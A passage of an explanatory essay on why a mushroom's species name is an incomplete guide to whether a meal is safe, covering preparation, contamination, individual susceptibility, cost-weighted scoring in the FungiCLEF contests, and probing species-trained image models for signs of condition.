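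Morels are an extreme case of a common problem with undercooked mushrooms. A contributor to Fungi Magazine who reviewed North American poisoning reports thinks undercooking causes many of the bad reactions to edible mushrooms. In Sardinia, 18 of the 164 patients had eaten their mushrooms raw. Cooking doesn't destroy amatoxins, however, and Brandecker and colleagues note that other methods of preparation don't either. A forager therefore needs to know the species before relying on cooking, because the good advice to cook a morel well would be dangerous if applied to a death cap.

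Whether a mushroom is safe to eat can also depend on whether the person drinks alcohol with it. The common ink cap (*Coprinopsis atramentaria*) contains coprine, which interferes with the breakdown of alcohol much as disulfiram does, a drug doctors prescribe to people who want to stop drinking. Someone who eats the mushroom with wine may flush, vomit and feel their heart race, while a companion who drank water notices nothing. The North American Mycological Association keeps a separate table of illnesses involving alcohol because some patients said they could eat the same mushrooms safely when they didn't drink. Alcohol certainly played a part in several other stomach and bowel cases.

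### Place

Mushrooms absorb substances from the ground they grow in. The North American Mycological Association warns about insecticides, herbicides and heavy metals in mushrooms from lawns, flower beds, roadsides and golf courses. Recent measurements complicate the natural conclusion that a forager needs to know whether the soil is clean.

Peña-Fernández, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Censored-Data-Aware Screening of Hazardous Metal(loid)s in Wild Mushrooms*, measured eleven elements in 121 mushrooms from parks and other green spaces in and around Leicester, in England. Cadmium, which damages the kidneys over years of exposure, was the main concern for several edible species. For the pavement mushroom (*Agaricus bitorquis*), the median was 2.968 milligrams of cadmium per kilogram of dried mushroom. Somebody who eats 300 grams of fresh mushrooms a week eats about 30 grams of dry matter,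 so the weekly intake is

0.030 kg × 2.968 mg/kg ≈ 0.089 mg.

The European Food Safety Authority sets the tolerable weekly intake of cadmium, the amount a person can take in every week for life without appreciable risk, at 2.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. For an adult of 70 kilograms, that is 0.175 milligrams a week. The mushrooms would contain 51% of this amount, or 73% if their cadmium level were near the top of the range for that species. Bread, vegetables and other foods add more cadmium. Nobody would feel ill after the meal, so this kind of harm does not appear in the records of poison centres.

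The researchers also compared metal levels in mushrooms and soil across eight parks, and found no reliable relationship for any of the six metals in their main comparison. A comparison of eight parks can detect only a strong pattern, and one mixed soil sample for a whole park may differ a good deal from the soil under a particular mushroom. Location may therefore still matter, but the result suggests that knowing a mushroom came from a clean park is less reassuring than it sounds.

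Species made a large difference. The same weekly portion of fairy ring champignons (*Marasmius oreades*) would supply only about 5% of the tolerable cadmium intake, a tenth of the figure for pavement mushrooms, although the researchers had only five fairy ring champignons. A species name can therefore provide useful information about metals, which a table with a single column for "edible" omits.

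### The amount and the person

Some people get cramps and diarrhoea from mushrooms that are fresh, well cooked and correctly identified. Mushrooms contain trehalose, a sugar that the gut can absorb only after an enzyme splits it. In people who make little of this enzyme, undigested trehalose upsets the bowel. Chitin, the tough material in mushroom cell walls, is also hard to digest. Assisi and colleagues think children cope worse with both, and advise against giving mushrooms to anyone under twelve, even after an inspector has approved them. Poland's sanitary inspectorate also advises young children and pregnant women not to eat mushrooms, according to Polskie Radio (2024).

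A person's response to a species can change over time. The contributor to Fungi Magazine describes people who become sensitive to morels or to *Leccinum*, a group of edible boletes, and then react more strongly with each meal. For them, having eaten the species many times without trouble does not guarantee that the next meal will be safe. Mushrooms can also cause allergies, and Nieminen and Mustonen cite a young woman who had a severe reaction to enoki.

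The most serious example is angel's wing (*Pleurocybella porrigens*), a mushroom that people in Japan had eaten as an ordinary food. In 2004 it caused 17 deaths there from acute brain disease. Most of the victims had chronic kidney failure and were on dialysis. Chemists suspect an unusual amino acid in the mushroom, and Nieminen and Mustonen conclude that the poisoning seemingly required an existing illness. A photograph of the mushroom couldn't have distinguished the people who died from those who ate it safely, because the relevant information was in their medical records.

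Specialists have disagreed for over twenty years about whether the yellow knight (*Tricholoma equestre*) is safe to eat in repeated large meals. People in much of Europe ate it until the 1990s. In the early 2000s, doctors in France and Poland described patients who had eaten a lot of it on several days in a row and then developed rhabdomyolysis, in which muscle fibres die and release their contents into the blood. The patients felt tired and weak, their legs stiffened and their urine turned dark. Three of them died. Doctors in Lithuania later reported four similar cases and another death.

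Researchers then fed the mushroom to mice and measured creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle. It rose at doses equivalent to a person eating 0.67 to 1 kilogram of fresh mushrooms a day for three days. But porcini, chanterelles and other popular species also raised it in mice that ate large amounts daily, and cultivated mushrooms had similar effects. Any mushroom may have this effect in sufficient quantity, and the yellow knight's bad reputation may be undeserved. However, doctors have not reported deaths of this kind from porcini, which people eat in great quantities. Nieminen and Mustonen suspect that this is why nobody proposes removing porcini from the list of edible species.

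In *The Yellow Knight Fights Back*, Klimaszyk and Rzymski (2018) defend the mushroom with figures from Poland's sanitary inspectorate. Over ten years, its registry listed five poisonings from the whole genus *Tricholoma*, all mild, and no case of muscle breakdown. They take this as a strong sign that the species is generally safe, but the registry is too incomplete to be strong evidence. It listed only 15 poisonings from mushrooms considered edible in the same period, while Gawlikowski, Romek and Satora found 400 in a single Polish study. Even if the two cover different years, a registry that misses most ordinary cases could easily miss a rare complication. Also, nobody confirmed the species from spores in any of the five cases.

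Defenders also suggest that the patients who died may have been unusually susceptible or may have eaten a lookalike. Both are possible, and reliably telling the members of this group apart takes DNA analysis. But neither explanation would help a forager much. Nieminen and Mustonen point out that mushrooms that no one can tell by eye from the safe form have very probably poisoned people, whatever a laboratory might call them. From a medical point of view, they consider the risk not worth taking, because no one can pick out the safe specimens or predict who will become seriously ill.

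### Whether "edible" is a property of a species

Experience with milkcaps casts doubt on the assumption, shared by both sides of the yellow knight dispute, that a species is either edible or not. Finns boil most milkcaps before eating them and harvest the rufous milkcap (*Lactarius rufus*) commercially, but in North America the same species is considered poisonous. The mushroom's chemistry may be the same in both places, since Nieminen and Mustonen attribute such disagreements largely to local traditions of preparation. Pickers take these traditions with them when they move. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Serious poisoning cases among foreign mushroom pickers* suggests that some foreign patients had gathered mushrooms that Norwegians don't regard as edible.

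One could reply that some species are poisonous beyond dispute. No recipe in any tradition makes a death cap safe to eat, so "poisonous" is about as solid a fact about the species as the colour of its spores.

The words "poisonous" and "edible" differ in how many cases they cover. The chance that a meal makes someone ill depends on the species, the condition of the specimen, the preparation, the amount and the eater. Calling a death cap poisonous means that this chance is high for practically every preparation and every eater, once the amount is more than a taste. Calling a morel edible means only that the chance is low for most people under some reasonable combination of condition, preparation and amount. The morels served to the Montana diners were the same species as those other cooks used from that lot, but the preparation was different. The forager wants to know the chance of illness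 for one particular combination, and the existence of a safe combination doesn't establish that this one is safe.

Italian mushroom inspectors use a scheme that accounts for some of this. The guide from Regione Piemonte has six categories: edible, conditionally edible, not recommended, harmless but without food value, inedible, and toxic. It states that these "do not represent absolute attributes of single mushroom species". To place a species, the compilers considered how people traditionally eat it in Italy, which poisonings doctors have recorded, what chemists have found in it, whether the law allows its sale, and how easily people confuse it with a dangerous lookalike. A harmless mushroom can therefore get a worse rating because a dangerous lookalike grows nearby.

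In the guide, a category is practical advice from someone accountable for it. Under Italian law, an inspector who examines a forager's basket must declare that the mushrooms are safe after suitable treatment and cooking, that they cannot be eaten, or that they should not be eaten. These categories apply only to specimens that the inspector has found fresh and properly stored. An app that copied "edible" from the guide would be using a label that is valid only if someone has checked the mushrooms' condition.

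## When a label is enough for a decision

A person who has picked a death cap needs only its name to decide what to do with it, but a person with a bag of porcini also needs to know their condition, which the photograph may not show. To distinguish these cases, let X be the photograph, S the true species, and U a variable that is 1 if the meal would make this person ill and 0 otherwise. Then P(U = 1 | S) is the chance of illness across all meals of a species, and P(U = 1 | S, X) is the chance across meals of that species whose photographs look like this one.

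### Two conditions on a label

The label *settles the need* when P(U = 1 | S) is either 0 or 1. The forager then needs to know only the species. The probability is very close to 1 for death caps, but it never reaches 0 for an edible species, because any mushroom can spoil.

The label contains all the information the photo has about U when U is independent of X given S, which means that P(U = 1 | S, X) equals P(U = 1 | S) for every photograph. Once the forager knows the species, looking at the photo again doesn't change the probability that U = 1.

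If the label settles the user's question, the photo can't add anything more, because the probability of the answer is already 0 or 1. But the photo may also add nothing when the label leaves the question open. Some tuna is safe to eat and some isn't, but a steak full of histamine can look just like a fresh one. A better camera or a larger network wouldn't help tell them apart. That requires another measurement, such as a laboratory test or a record of the fish's temperature since it was caught.

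Ackee on the tree meets neither condition. The species name covers both ripe and unripe fruit, and the photograph shows whether the pod has opened. The developers discarded that useful evidence when they chose "ackee" as the label.

Porcini fall between tuna and ackee, because a photograph can show slime on the cap but not larvae inside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of porcini meals make somebody ill. One porcini photograph in 20 shows a slimy cap, and the chance of illness is 43% for those mushrooms and 3% for the rest. An app that returns only "porcini" leaves every user with the 5% average, which is slightly too high for most of them and far too low for the one with the slimy mushrooms. Experiments are needed to find out how much real photographs show of a specimen's condition.

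The data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, implies that nobody can learn more about U from something computed from the photograph than from the photograph itself. An ideal reader with the photograph could run the app on it and use only the name, so having the photograph can't leave that reader worse off. The name is as informative as the photograph only if the photograph adds nothing about safety for a reader who already has the name.

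The inequality covers the app's answer, which the app computes from pixels, but not the true species, which a mycologist may have established from spores or DNA. A very young death cap can look like a puffball in every photograph of its outside, so the name of its true species contains information that those photographs lack.

The ideal reader also knows every relevant probability, which no forager does. A forager who can't learn anything from a photograph of an unfamiliar mushroom can still look up its name and find out what happened to other people who ate it. A name can therefore be more useful than the photograph it came from, even though it contains less information. This supports using species as the target, but it doesn't require an app to return only the name.

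### A thousand baskets

How much the omitted information matters depends on how often it would have changed the outcome and how bad that outcome was. The invented numbers below show how one can be high while the other is low.

Suppose an app has accepted 1,000 baskets of mushrooms as edible. Of these, 20 hold a poisonous species, and all 20 would make somebody ill. The other 980 hold edible species, but 5% of them, or 49, are in an unsafe state. That makes 69 unsafe baskets.

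Now suppose the developers perfect the naming. The app rejects the 20 poisonous baskets and accepts the other 980, of which 49 are still unsafe. The residual risk is 5%, or 50 for every 1,000 baskets accepted.

Perfect naming reduces the number of unsafe baskets only from 69 to 50 per 1,000, but this count understates the benefit because a poisonous species usually does more harm than a spoiled edible one. Suppose a poisonous basket does 100 units of harm and a spoiled one does 1. Perfect naming then reduces the total harm from 20 × 100 + 49 × 1 = 2,049 units to 50. The table also includes an app that detects every unsafe state but is no better at naming species.

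| App | Unsafe baskets per 1,000 accepted | Cost per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69 | 2,049 |
| Names every species correctly | 50 | 50 |
| Detects every unsafe state, names no better | 21 | 2,103 |

The app that detects unsafe states prevents far more illnesses, but it does almost nothing about the cost. The cost per 1,000 even rises slightly, because the 20 poisonous baskets are a larger share of those the app accepts. Most illnesses come from unsafe states that the species name omits, but poisonous species account for nearly all of the harm when illnesses are weighted by severity. This is the best case for species as a proxy, and a developer who could record only one property of each mushroom would be right to record the species.

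The conclusion doesn't depend much on the figure of 100. With these frequencies, naming errors account for more of the harm than spoilage does as long as a poisonous basket is at least two and a half times as bad as a spoiled one. The conclusion also holds if edible species occasionally cause serious harm, as in Montana, where two of the diners who ate morels died. If two of the 50 remaining baskets turned out as badly as a poisonous one, the total harm after perfect naming would be 248, still an eighth of the original.

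Real figures on severity vary widely. *Using deep convolutional neural networks to classify poisonous and edible mushrooms* (2022) cites Chinese surveillance data with 38,676 illnesses and 788 deaths from mushroom outbreaks between 2010 and 2022, or about one death for every 49 illnesses. The American figures, 52 deaths among at least 133,000 reported poisonings, give about one in 2,600. The difference probably reflects which cases get reported as well as what people eat. If a death is about 4,900 times as bad as an upset stomach, then at the Chinese rate deaths alone would bring the average harm of an illness to 100 units. Many people would consider a death even worse than that.

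The frequency of poisonous baskets matters more. If an app or a forager lets through fewer than about one poisonous basket in 2,000, spoiled baskets account for more of the harm, even if a poisonous basket is counted as 100 times as bad as a spoiled one. An experienced picker who gathers only porcini and chanterelles may already be well below that rate. A better species identifier would help such a person little, but for a beginner using the same app it is almost the only improvement that matters.

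### How sure a forager must be before eating

A forager doesn't need certainty to make a reasonable decision. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois set out the usual method, which is to assign a loss to each decision under each possible truth and then compare the expected losses. (The slides call the expected loss "risk", whereas residual risk here means a probability.)

Let p be the probability that the meal is unsafe. A safe meal brings a benefit b, an unsafe one does harm h, and leaving the mushrooms alone brings neither. The expected value of eating is

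(1 − p)b − ph.

This is positive when b is greater than p(b + h), so the forager should eat only if

p < b / (b + h).

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. If harm and benefit are equal, it is 50%.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses a similar example to show that the most likely class is not always the one to act on. Its classifier gives a mushroom a 20% chance of being a death cap. "Not a death cap" is four times as likely, but no sensible person would eat the mushroom. The textbook sets the harm of eating a death cap at infinity. This makes the threshold zero, which would rule out even supermarket mushrooms, because the probability of poisoning is never exactly zero. The harm has to be finite for the calculation to distinguish mushrooms that are reasonable to eat from those that are too risky.

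In the basket example, suppose a good meal brings 1 unit of benefit and a spoiled one brings 1 unit of harm. Eating all 1,000 of the originally accepted baskets would bring 931 units of benefit and 2,049 of harm, so these foragers would do better to eat none of them. If every basket were named correctly, 1,000 accepted baskets would bring 950 units of benefit and 50 of harm. The species name alone would then be enough for these foragers to justify eating, even though one basket in 20 would be spoiled.

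A correct label isn't enough for everybody. A residual risk of 5% is too high for anyone who would lose more than 19 times as much from a bad meal as they would gain from a good one. A small child or a patient with kidney failure could easily be in this group. They should refuse the same correctly named basket that a healthy adult could reasonably accept, unless somebody has checked its condition.

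The threshold also shows when discarded evidence matters. In the earlier example, the chance of illness was 5% for porcini in general, 43% for slimy ones and 3% for the rest. Four kinds of forager would use these numbers differently:

- If the harm is less than about 1.3 times the benefit, it is worth eating even the slimy ones, and the photograph changes nothing.
- If it is between 1.3 and 19 times the benefit, a forager who has only the name eats everything, and the photograph would have spared them the slimy ones.
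- If it is between 19 and about 32 times, a forager who has only the name eats nothing, and the photograph would have let them enjoy the firm ones.
- Above that, they should refuse all porcini whatever the photograph shows.

A label can therefore be enough for a decision even if it doesn't settle the user's question or capture all the information in the photo. It is enough whenever the missing evidence couldn't move p across the user's threshold. Since the threshold depends on the user, a developer can't tell from the dataset alone whether a label is enough.

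### Scoring mistakes by their cost

The organisers of FungiCLEF, an annual contest in identifying fungi from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, have tried to score some mistakes more harshly than others. According to the contest's ImageCLEF page, this is because a mushroom's toxicity can be crucial to a picker's decision.

*Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) defines several penalties for the same set of answers. Track 1 adds 1 point for each wrong name. Track 2 considers only whether the true species and the predicted one are poisonous. A poisonous species predicted as edible adds 100 points, and an edible one predicted as poisonous adds 1. Track 3 sums the two penalties, for a user who wants both the name and a warning. The score on each track is the average penalty per observation, so lower is better.

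| True species and specimen | Model's answer | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porcini, fresh | Another edible species | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Porcini, fresh | Death cap | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Death cap | Another poisonous species | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Death cap | Porcini | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Porcini, rotten | Porcini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2023 contest also had a Track 4 for users who collect data for biologists. The penalty was 10 points for missing a species that wasn't in the training data, but only 0.1 for calling a known species "unknown", because losing a new species matters much more to a biologist than having to check a false alarm. The track used the same labels as the others and differed only in its assumed user.

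In *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, Picek, Šulc and Matas (2024) kept the weights of 100 and 1 and used Track 3 for the official ranking. FungiTastic uses the same weights in its cost-sensitive test. Picek and colleagues justify the imbalance there by noting that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill, while the opposite mistake at worst leaves an empty basket. Because FungiTastic's "poisonous" label also covers inedible species, the 100 points also apply to fungi that are merely tough.

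With these weights, if p is the probability that the species is poisonous, answering "edible" has an expected loss of 100p and answering "poisonous" has an expected loss of 1 − p. "Edible" has the lower expected loss only when p is below 1/101. The same threshold applies to a forager deciding whether to eat the species if the harm from eating a poisonous one is 100 times the benefit from eating an edible one.

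Poisonous species account for only 12,977 of the 295,938 training photographs, or 4.4% (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024), which makes the weights important. A program that called every mushroom edible would be right about edibility for more than 95% of these photographs but would have a Track 2 score of about 4.4. A program that called every mushroom poisonous would be wrong about nearly all of them and score about 0.96.

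### What happened when teams optimised for cost

The winners of the 2024 contest achieved most of their reduction in dangerous errors with a simple rule applied to the network's output. The rule, described by Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*, moves the highest-confidence poisonous species to the top of the list if its confidence is more than a set fraction of the leader's. If the fraction were one tenth, a poisonous species with confidence above 0.04 would displace an edible one at 0.40. In the earlier example, the fool's funnel would move above the miller, and the user would see a warning.

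On their validation data, this rule reduced the Track 2 score from 0.181 to 0.076 but raised the share of wrong names from 41.0% to 41.6%. Per thousand observations, that means six more wrong names and, based on the contest weights, slightly more than one poisonous mushroom kept from passing as edible. Most foragers would accept that trade, but someone cataloguing the mushrooms in a wood would not.

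With only two candidate species and accurate probabilities, weights of 100 and 1 would give a fraction of one hundredth. But the Track 2 score had already stopped improving when Wolf and colleagues lowered the fraction from a tenth to a twentieth. This is probably because the network's confidences in unlikely species were too high, so that a confidence of a few per cent meant a much smaller real chance. A developer who wants to apply an eating threshold first has to check that the network's confidences are accurate probabilities, because the formula assumes they are.

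Wolf and colleagues won because of the cost-based scoring, even though they got 31.1% of names wrong on the final test and the runner-up got only 24.4% wrong. The runner-up's Track 2 score, where lower is better, was nearly twice as high. A third team had the best Track 2 score but misnamed 39.0% of the observations.

In *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning*, Chiu, Heil and colleagues (2024) instead built the warning into training by adding a second penalty, at a tenth of its full weight, for wrong predictions of whether the species was poisonous. Their official entry scored 1.604 on Track 2, probably worse than calling every mushroom poisonous. They attributed this score to trouble with the submission platform and a poorly tuned model. A later version scored 0.129 and would have won on Track 3.

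Their development results include a case where a more accurate model made more dangerous errors. Of the six individual models they report, the least accurate, at 72.2%, also had the lowest Track 2 score, 0.282, where lower is safer. Combining the best models from two training runs raised accuracy to 78.0%, higher than any single model, but gave a Track 2 score of 0.385. On a test set of about 20,000 cases, that difference means roughly 20 more poisonous mushrooms predicted as edible. Chance may explain part of the difference because there were so few dangerous errors, but anyone choosing among these models by accuracy alone would have picked a more dangerous one.

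The 2025 contest dropped the penalties. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* (Janouskova, Matas and Picek, 2025) explains that the contest covered rare species with at most four training observations each and ranked teams by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true species is among the model's five best guesses. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (Traore, Hervet and Couturier, 2025) calls the same measure Recall@5. The winning team scored 78.9%.

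Janouskova and colleagues rightly argue that five plausible names make a useful shortlist for an expert. A forager who sees four edible species and then a death cap on the list has reason to leave the mushroom alone, but the contest counted the list as equally successful whichever of the five the mushroom was. One team trained a network to predict poisonousness along with genus and species, a method borrowed from the 2024 scoring. *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification* reports that top-5 accuracy fell from 44.4% to 39.2% with the extra tasks. Those tasks may have reduced dangerous errors, but the team had no reason to check because the contest did not score such errors separately.

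### Why new weights leave the target unchanged

In all of these contests, the cost of an answer depends on two things, the true species s and the predicted species ŝ. The score is the average

L = (W(s₁, ŝ₁) + W(s₂, ŝ₂) + … + W(sₙ, ŝₙ)) / n,

where W is the table of costs. Suppose somebody replaced every fresh porcini in the test set with a rotten one and the model gave the same answers. Not one term in the sum would change. This would remain true if the organisers raised the penalty from 100 to a million, because W has no entry for rot.

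A model that identifies every species correctly gets a perfect score of 0 on Tracks 1, 2 and 3, whatever the weights. In the basket example, 50 of every 1,000 baskets the same model accepts are unsafe. The weights affect which mistakes a model makes when the species is uncertain, but they can't help it distinguish two specimens that share a label.

Heavier penalties make a model more cautious, so it rejects more mushrooms, including some spoiled ones. But if it rejects 100 of the 980 edible baskets at random, it removes only about five of the 49 unsafe ones, and 5% of the rest are still unsafe. That rate would drop only if the extra rejections happened to fall disproportionately on decayed mushrooms, as the errors did in the earlier porcini test set.

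Wolf and colleagues note that Track 2 also treats species missing from the training data as edible. A model therefore loses a point for warning against an unfamiliar mushroom, and 100 points for answering "unknown" when the species is poisonous. But a sensible forager leaves an unknown mushroom in the ground, so the warning does no harm and "unknown" is a safe answer.

Developers can improve on this while still predicting species. FungiTastic's documentation page *Cost-sensitive Classification* invites users to define their own costs for specific errors. A developer could replace the yes-or-no toxicity value with an estimate of P(U = 1 | S) for each species, multiplied by the usual severity. Morels would then get a higher cost than chanterelles if more people fall ill from them, and a tough but harmless fungus would no longer get the same cost as a death cap. This estimate would be more informative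 than "edible", and it is the most that a species name can contribute to the decision.

But every morel would still get the same number, whether the cook served it raw or fried it for twenty minutes. A loss that differs between raw and fried morels has to depend on U as well as S, and a dataset of species names doesn't record U.

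## What a model trained on species names learns besides names

An image classifier first turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, called features, and then computes species scores from them. Training on species names pushes the classifier to give fresh and rotten porcini the same label, but their features may still differ. If they do, a developer could use them to detect rot without training a new network, but if training has erased the difference, the developer would have to start again with other labels. Researchers have tested this on wildlife photographs by checking whether the features of networks trained on species names also reflect an animal's age, sex, health and behaviour.

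### How probing works

The usual method is *probing*. A researcher freezes the trained network's weights, runs photographs through it, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some other property from the network's features. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced a version that works much like the Perceptron but takes these features as inputs instead of pixels. For example, a probe trained on photographs labelled by the bird's age could output "juvenile" if its weighted sum of the features is positive and "adult" otherwise.

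The probe is deliberately simple because a large one might learn to recognise age by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. But a simple probe can miss information that is present in a more complex form. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) explains that linear probes underestimate how much information a layer contains, and that their estimates often peak in the middle of a network. A rise towards the middle means that the information gets easier to read, since the data processing inequality rules out the network gaining information about the photograph. Age may therefore still be present in the last layer even if a probe fails to find it there.

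*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several criticisms of probing, including the choice of baseline. A probe's 86% accuracy is less impressive if the same probe gets 84% on a network that learned something else.

### Age and health in a species classifier

*Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (Van Horn, Cole and colleagues, 2021) introduces NeWT (Natural World Tasks), a set of 164 yes-or-no tasks. Of these, 102 involve distinguishing two similar species. Others involve telling whether a whimbrel hatched this year, whether a plant is diseased or whether two lizards are mating. Each task has 200 to 400 photographs, split about evenly between yes and no and between training and testing, so guessing is right about 50% of the time.

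They compared networks of the same design trained on different images. One learned to name 10,000 species from 2.7 million photographs on iNaturalist, a site where volunteers post sightings. It started from random weights, so its features came entirely from those photographs and their names. Another learned the categories of ImageNet, a general image collection. A third learned from the iNaturalist photographs without labels, using SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some groups of tasks.

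| Tasks (number) | Species names | ImageNet categories | Same wildlife photographs, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (14) | 89.3 | 79.3 | 68.8 |
| Health (9) | 86.4 | 84.1 | 82.3 |
| Behaviour (16) | 75.5 | 71.5 | 67.4 |
| Surroundings (8) | 75.9 | 81.3 | 82.2 |
| Similar species (102) | 81.6 | 72.5 | 66.1 |

Learning names clearly made age easier to detect, although the labels didn't include age. A likely reason is that iNaturalist files larvae and adults under one name, so a network has to learn what both look like to name them correctly. The 20-point lead over the network trained without labels probably overstates the benefit of names, because SimCLR's standard settings suit pictures in which the subject fills more of the frame.

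The results on health, which is closer to what a forager needs, are less encouraging. The species network beat the ImageNet one by 2.3 points, but with 100 to 200 test photographs per task, chance could move either score by about two points. The species network could still detect signs of disease, but training on names may not have added much to what a general network learns anyway. The species network did worse on surroundings, perhaps because a photograph's setting often helps little in naming what is in it.

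Training on more labeled photographs mainly improved species naming. When Van Horn and colleagues increased the training set from 500,000 photographs to 2.7 million, naming accuracy rose from 61.6% to 74.6%, but the average score on NeWT rose only from 78.2% to 80.6%.

### Why life stage can survive

Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BioCLIP 2*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 214 million photographs of 952,257 species and other groups. Their model has one network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training moves each photograph's numbers closer to those of its own label, which gives the organism's place in the biological classification or its common name, and further from those of other labels. The model started from CLIP, a general model trained on captioned pictures, and its training also included 26 million more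 such pictures. It is therefore weaker evidence about what a model can learn from names alone than the network that started from random weights.

BioCLIP 2 scored 89.1% on NeWT, compared with 83.4% for the CLIP model it started from. It also improved on four other benchmarks, but three of them have little to do with an individual's condition. Those three cover the habitats and ecological roles of fish, the traits of whole animal classes, and the sorting of plant specimens into known and new species, so a model can do well on them by recognising the species or its relatives.

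The fourth test, PlantDoc, uses photographs of diseased leaves, with only one training photograph per class. BioCLIP 2 got 40.4% right and CLIP got 22.3%. But the same design as BioCLIP 2 got 38.7% when trained on 10 million species photographs, and DINOv2, a general model trained without labels, got 38.6%. These scores have margins of three to four points, so the test can't show that the other 200 million photographs helped with disease.

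Gu and colleagues also tested whether a model loses information about life stage and sex as training goes on. There was reason to expect this, because earlier work had found that long training of ordinary classifiers can collapse all the examples of a class onto a single point. For life stage, they reused the NeWT photographs of juveniles and adults. For sex, they picked 81 bird species whose males and females look different and set aside 20 photographs of each sex per species for testing. In one test, a classifier had to distinguish juveniles from adults or males from females. In the other, a classifier learned species from juveniles or females only and then had to name the species of adults or males. Scores on both tests improved as the training set grew from 1 million to 214 million photographs. The model's features became more useful for determining a bird's age, even as the model got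 better at ignoring age when naming the species.

Their explanation starts from how the model scores a photograph. Let μₛ be the typical list of numbers for species s, and let δ be the difference between that list and one particular photograph's. The model multiplies the photograph's list by each species' list, number by number, and adds up the products. The score for species k is therefore

(μₛ + δ)·μₖ = μₛ·μₖ + δ·μₖ.

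If δ is at right angles to the species lists, the last term is zero and the score doesn't change. In an invented model with only three numbers, the species list is (1, 0, 0) for porcini and (0, 1, 0) for chanterelles. A fresh porcini gives (1, 0, 0.3) and a slimy one gives (1, 0, −0.3). Both score 1 for porcini and 0 for chanterelle, so corrections based on these scores don't favor removing the third number. A probe that reads that number can perfectly separate the fresh porcini from the slimy one.

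A real model such as BioCLIP 2 represents each photograph with only 768 numbers, so hardly any direction could be at right angles to all 952,257 labels at once. But the formula that Gu and colleagues derive gives substantial weight only to species that the model might confuse with the correct one, which makes the condition much easier to meet approximately.

The derivation shows that training can leave such differences intact, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved that more data makes them easier to separate. In their measurements, the average juvenile and the average adult moved closer together as the data grew. Juveniles and adults still became easier to tell apart because the scatter within each group shrank even faster.

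This may not hold for a mushroom app. Gu and colleagues partly attribute the lack of collapse to their model having far more classes than features, and the species network tested on NeWT also had more classes than features. An app that recognises 210 species probably has more features than classes, so training might remove more of the variation within each species. A probe and a few hundred labelled photographs would be enough to find out for any particular app.

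### Encoded but not reported

In the three-number example, the fresh and the slimy porcini have identical species scores. Because the difference between them doesn't affect those scores, training doesn't push the model to discard it. For the same reason, a user who sees only names and confidences can't tell which porcini is slimy, however clearly the features encode it.

A model that accepts text might avoid this problem, because the user can describe the condition. *INQUIRE* (Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) tested such searches on almost five million iNaturalist photographs. The 250 searches came from interviews with experts and from the ecological literature, and annotators marked the photographs that matched. One search is for a blackening waxcap that has turned fully black, and another is for a lilac bonnet whose upturned edges show its gills. Without extra training, the models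 ranked the photographs by similarity to the text. A model scored 100 only if matching photographs filled the top of its list.

One of the models was the first BioCLIP, a smaller predecessor of BioCLIP 2 that also learned mainly from taxonomic names. It scored higher than a general CLIP model of the same size on searches for a species, with 24.2 against 15.3. But it scored lower in 14 of the 15 categories that weren't about naming species, including health and disease (10.1 against 18.1) and feeding (0.0 against 9.4).

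When the models only had to reorder 100 preselected photographs, BioCLIP scored 34.9 on life stage and the general model scored 22.7. BioCLIP's higher score may come from recognising species rather than life stages, because many of these searches name a species, such as "caterpillar of Gulf Fritillary butterfly". A model that put the right butterfly first would gain points even if it ignored the word "caterpillar".

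BioCLIP looks much better with a probe. Gu and colleagues report that it scores 82.7% on NeWT, close to the 83.4% of a larger general CLIP model. The comparison is only suggestive, because most NeWT tasks are about species, which favors BioCLIP. Still, the result is consistent with BioCLIP's image features containing a good deal of information about condition while its text encoder has mostly learned names.

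General models also did poorly on life stage in 2024. When GPT-4o reordered the preselected photographs, it scored 82.4 on signs of human impact, such as a leopard on a road, but 41.2 on life stage, its lowest category. Current chatbots may well do better.

### What a repair would take

A probe needs very little data, which is a reason for optimism. The NeWT probes learned from 100 to 200 photographs per task, while the underlying network needed 2.7 million. Labels for visible properties can also be quick and cheap to collect. The annotators for INQUIRE judged 194,334 photographs at about 3.3 seconds each, and Vendrow and colleagues spent $2,325 on the work. Existing species names sped this up because annotators could filter by species before looking for the condition.

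Suppose a developer trains a probe for spoilage that is right 86% of the time on both safe and unsafe porcini, about as accurate as the NeWT probes were on health. Of 1,000 correctly named baskets, 50 are unsafe. The probe rejects 43 of these and 133 of the 950 good ones. This lowers the unsafe share from 5% of all baskets to about 0.8% of those accepted. Many foragers would give up 133 good meals for that reduction, and those at greatest risk from a bad one should.

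But this assumes that every unsafe basket looks unsafe. If only half of them do, and the probe treats the others like good mushrooms, 3% of the accepted baskets are still unsafe.

The probe also needs labels for the property the user cares about, and the network can't supply them. Somebody has to decide how much slime is too much. Labels based on how a mushroom looks bring back a milder form of the proxy problem, since people can misjudge it. The probe could also learn a shortcut like the wicker baskets, for example if only the rotten porcini were photographed on a kitchen table.

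*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, stresses that a successful probe shows only that a property can be read from the features, not that the network uses it. This doesn't matter if the developer adds the probe's warning to the screen. But if the developer leaves the app as it was, finding that rot is readable gives no reason to think that "edible" now takes rot into account.

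### What no photograph shows

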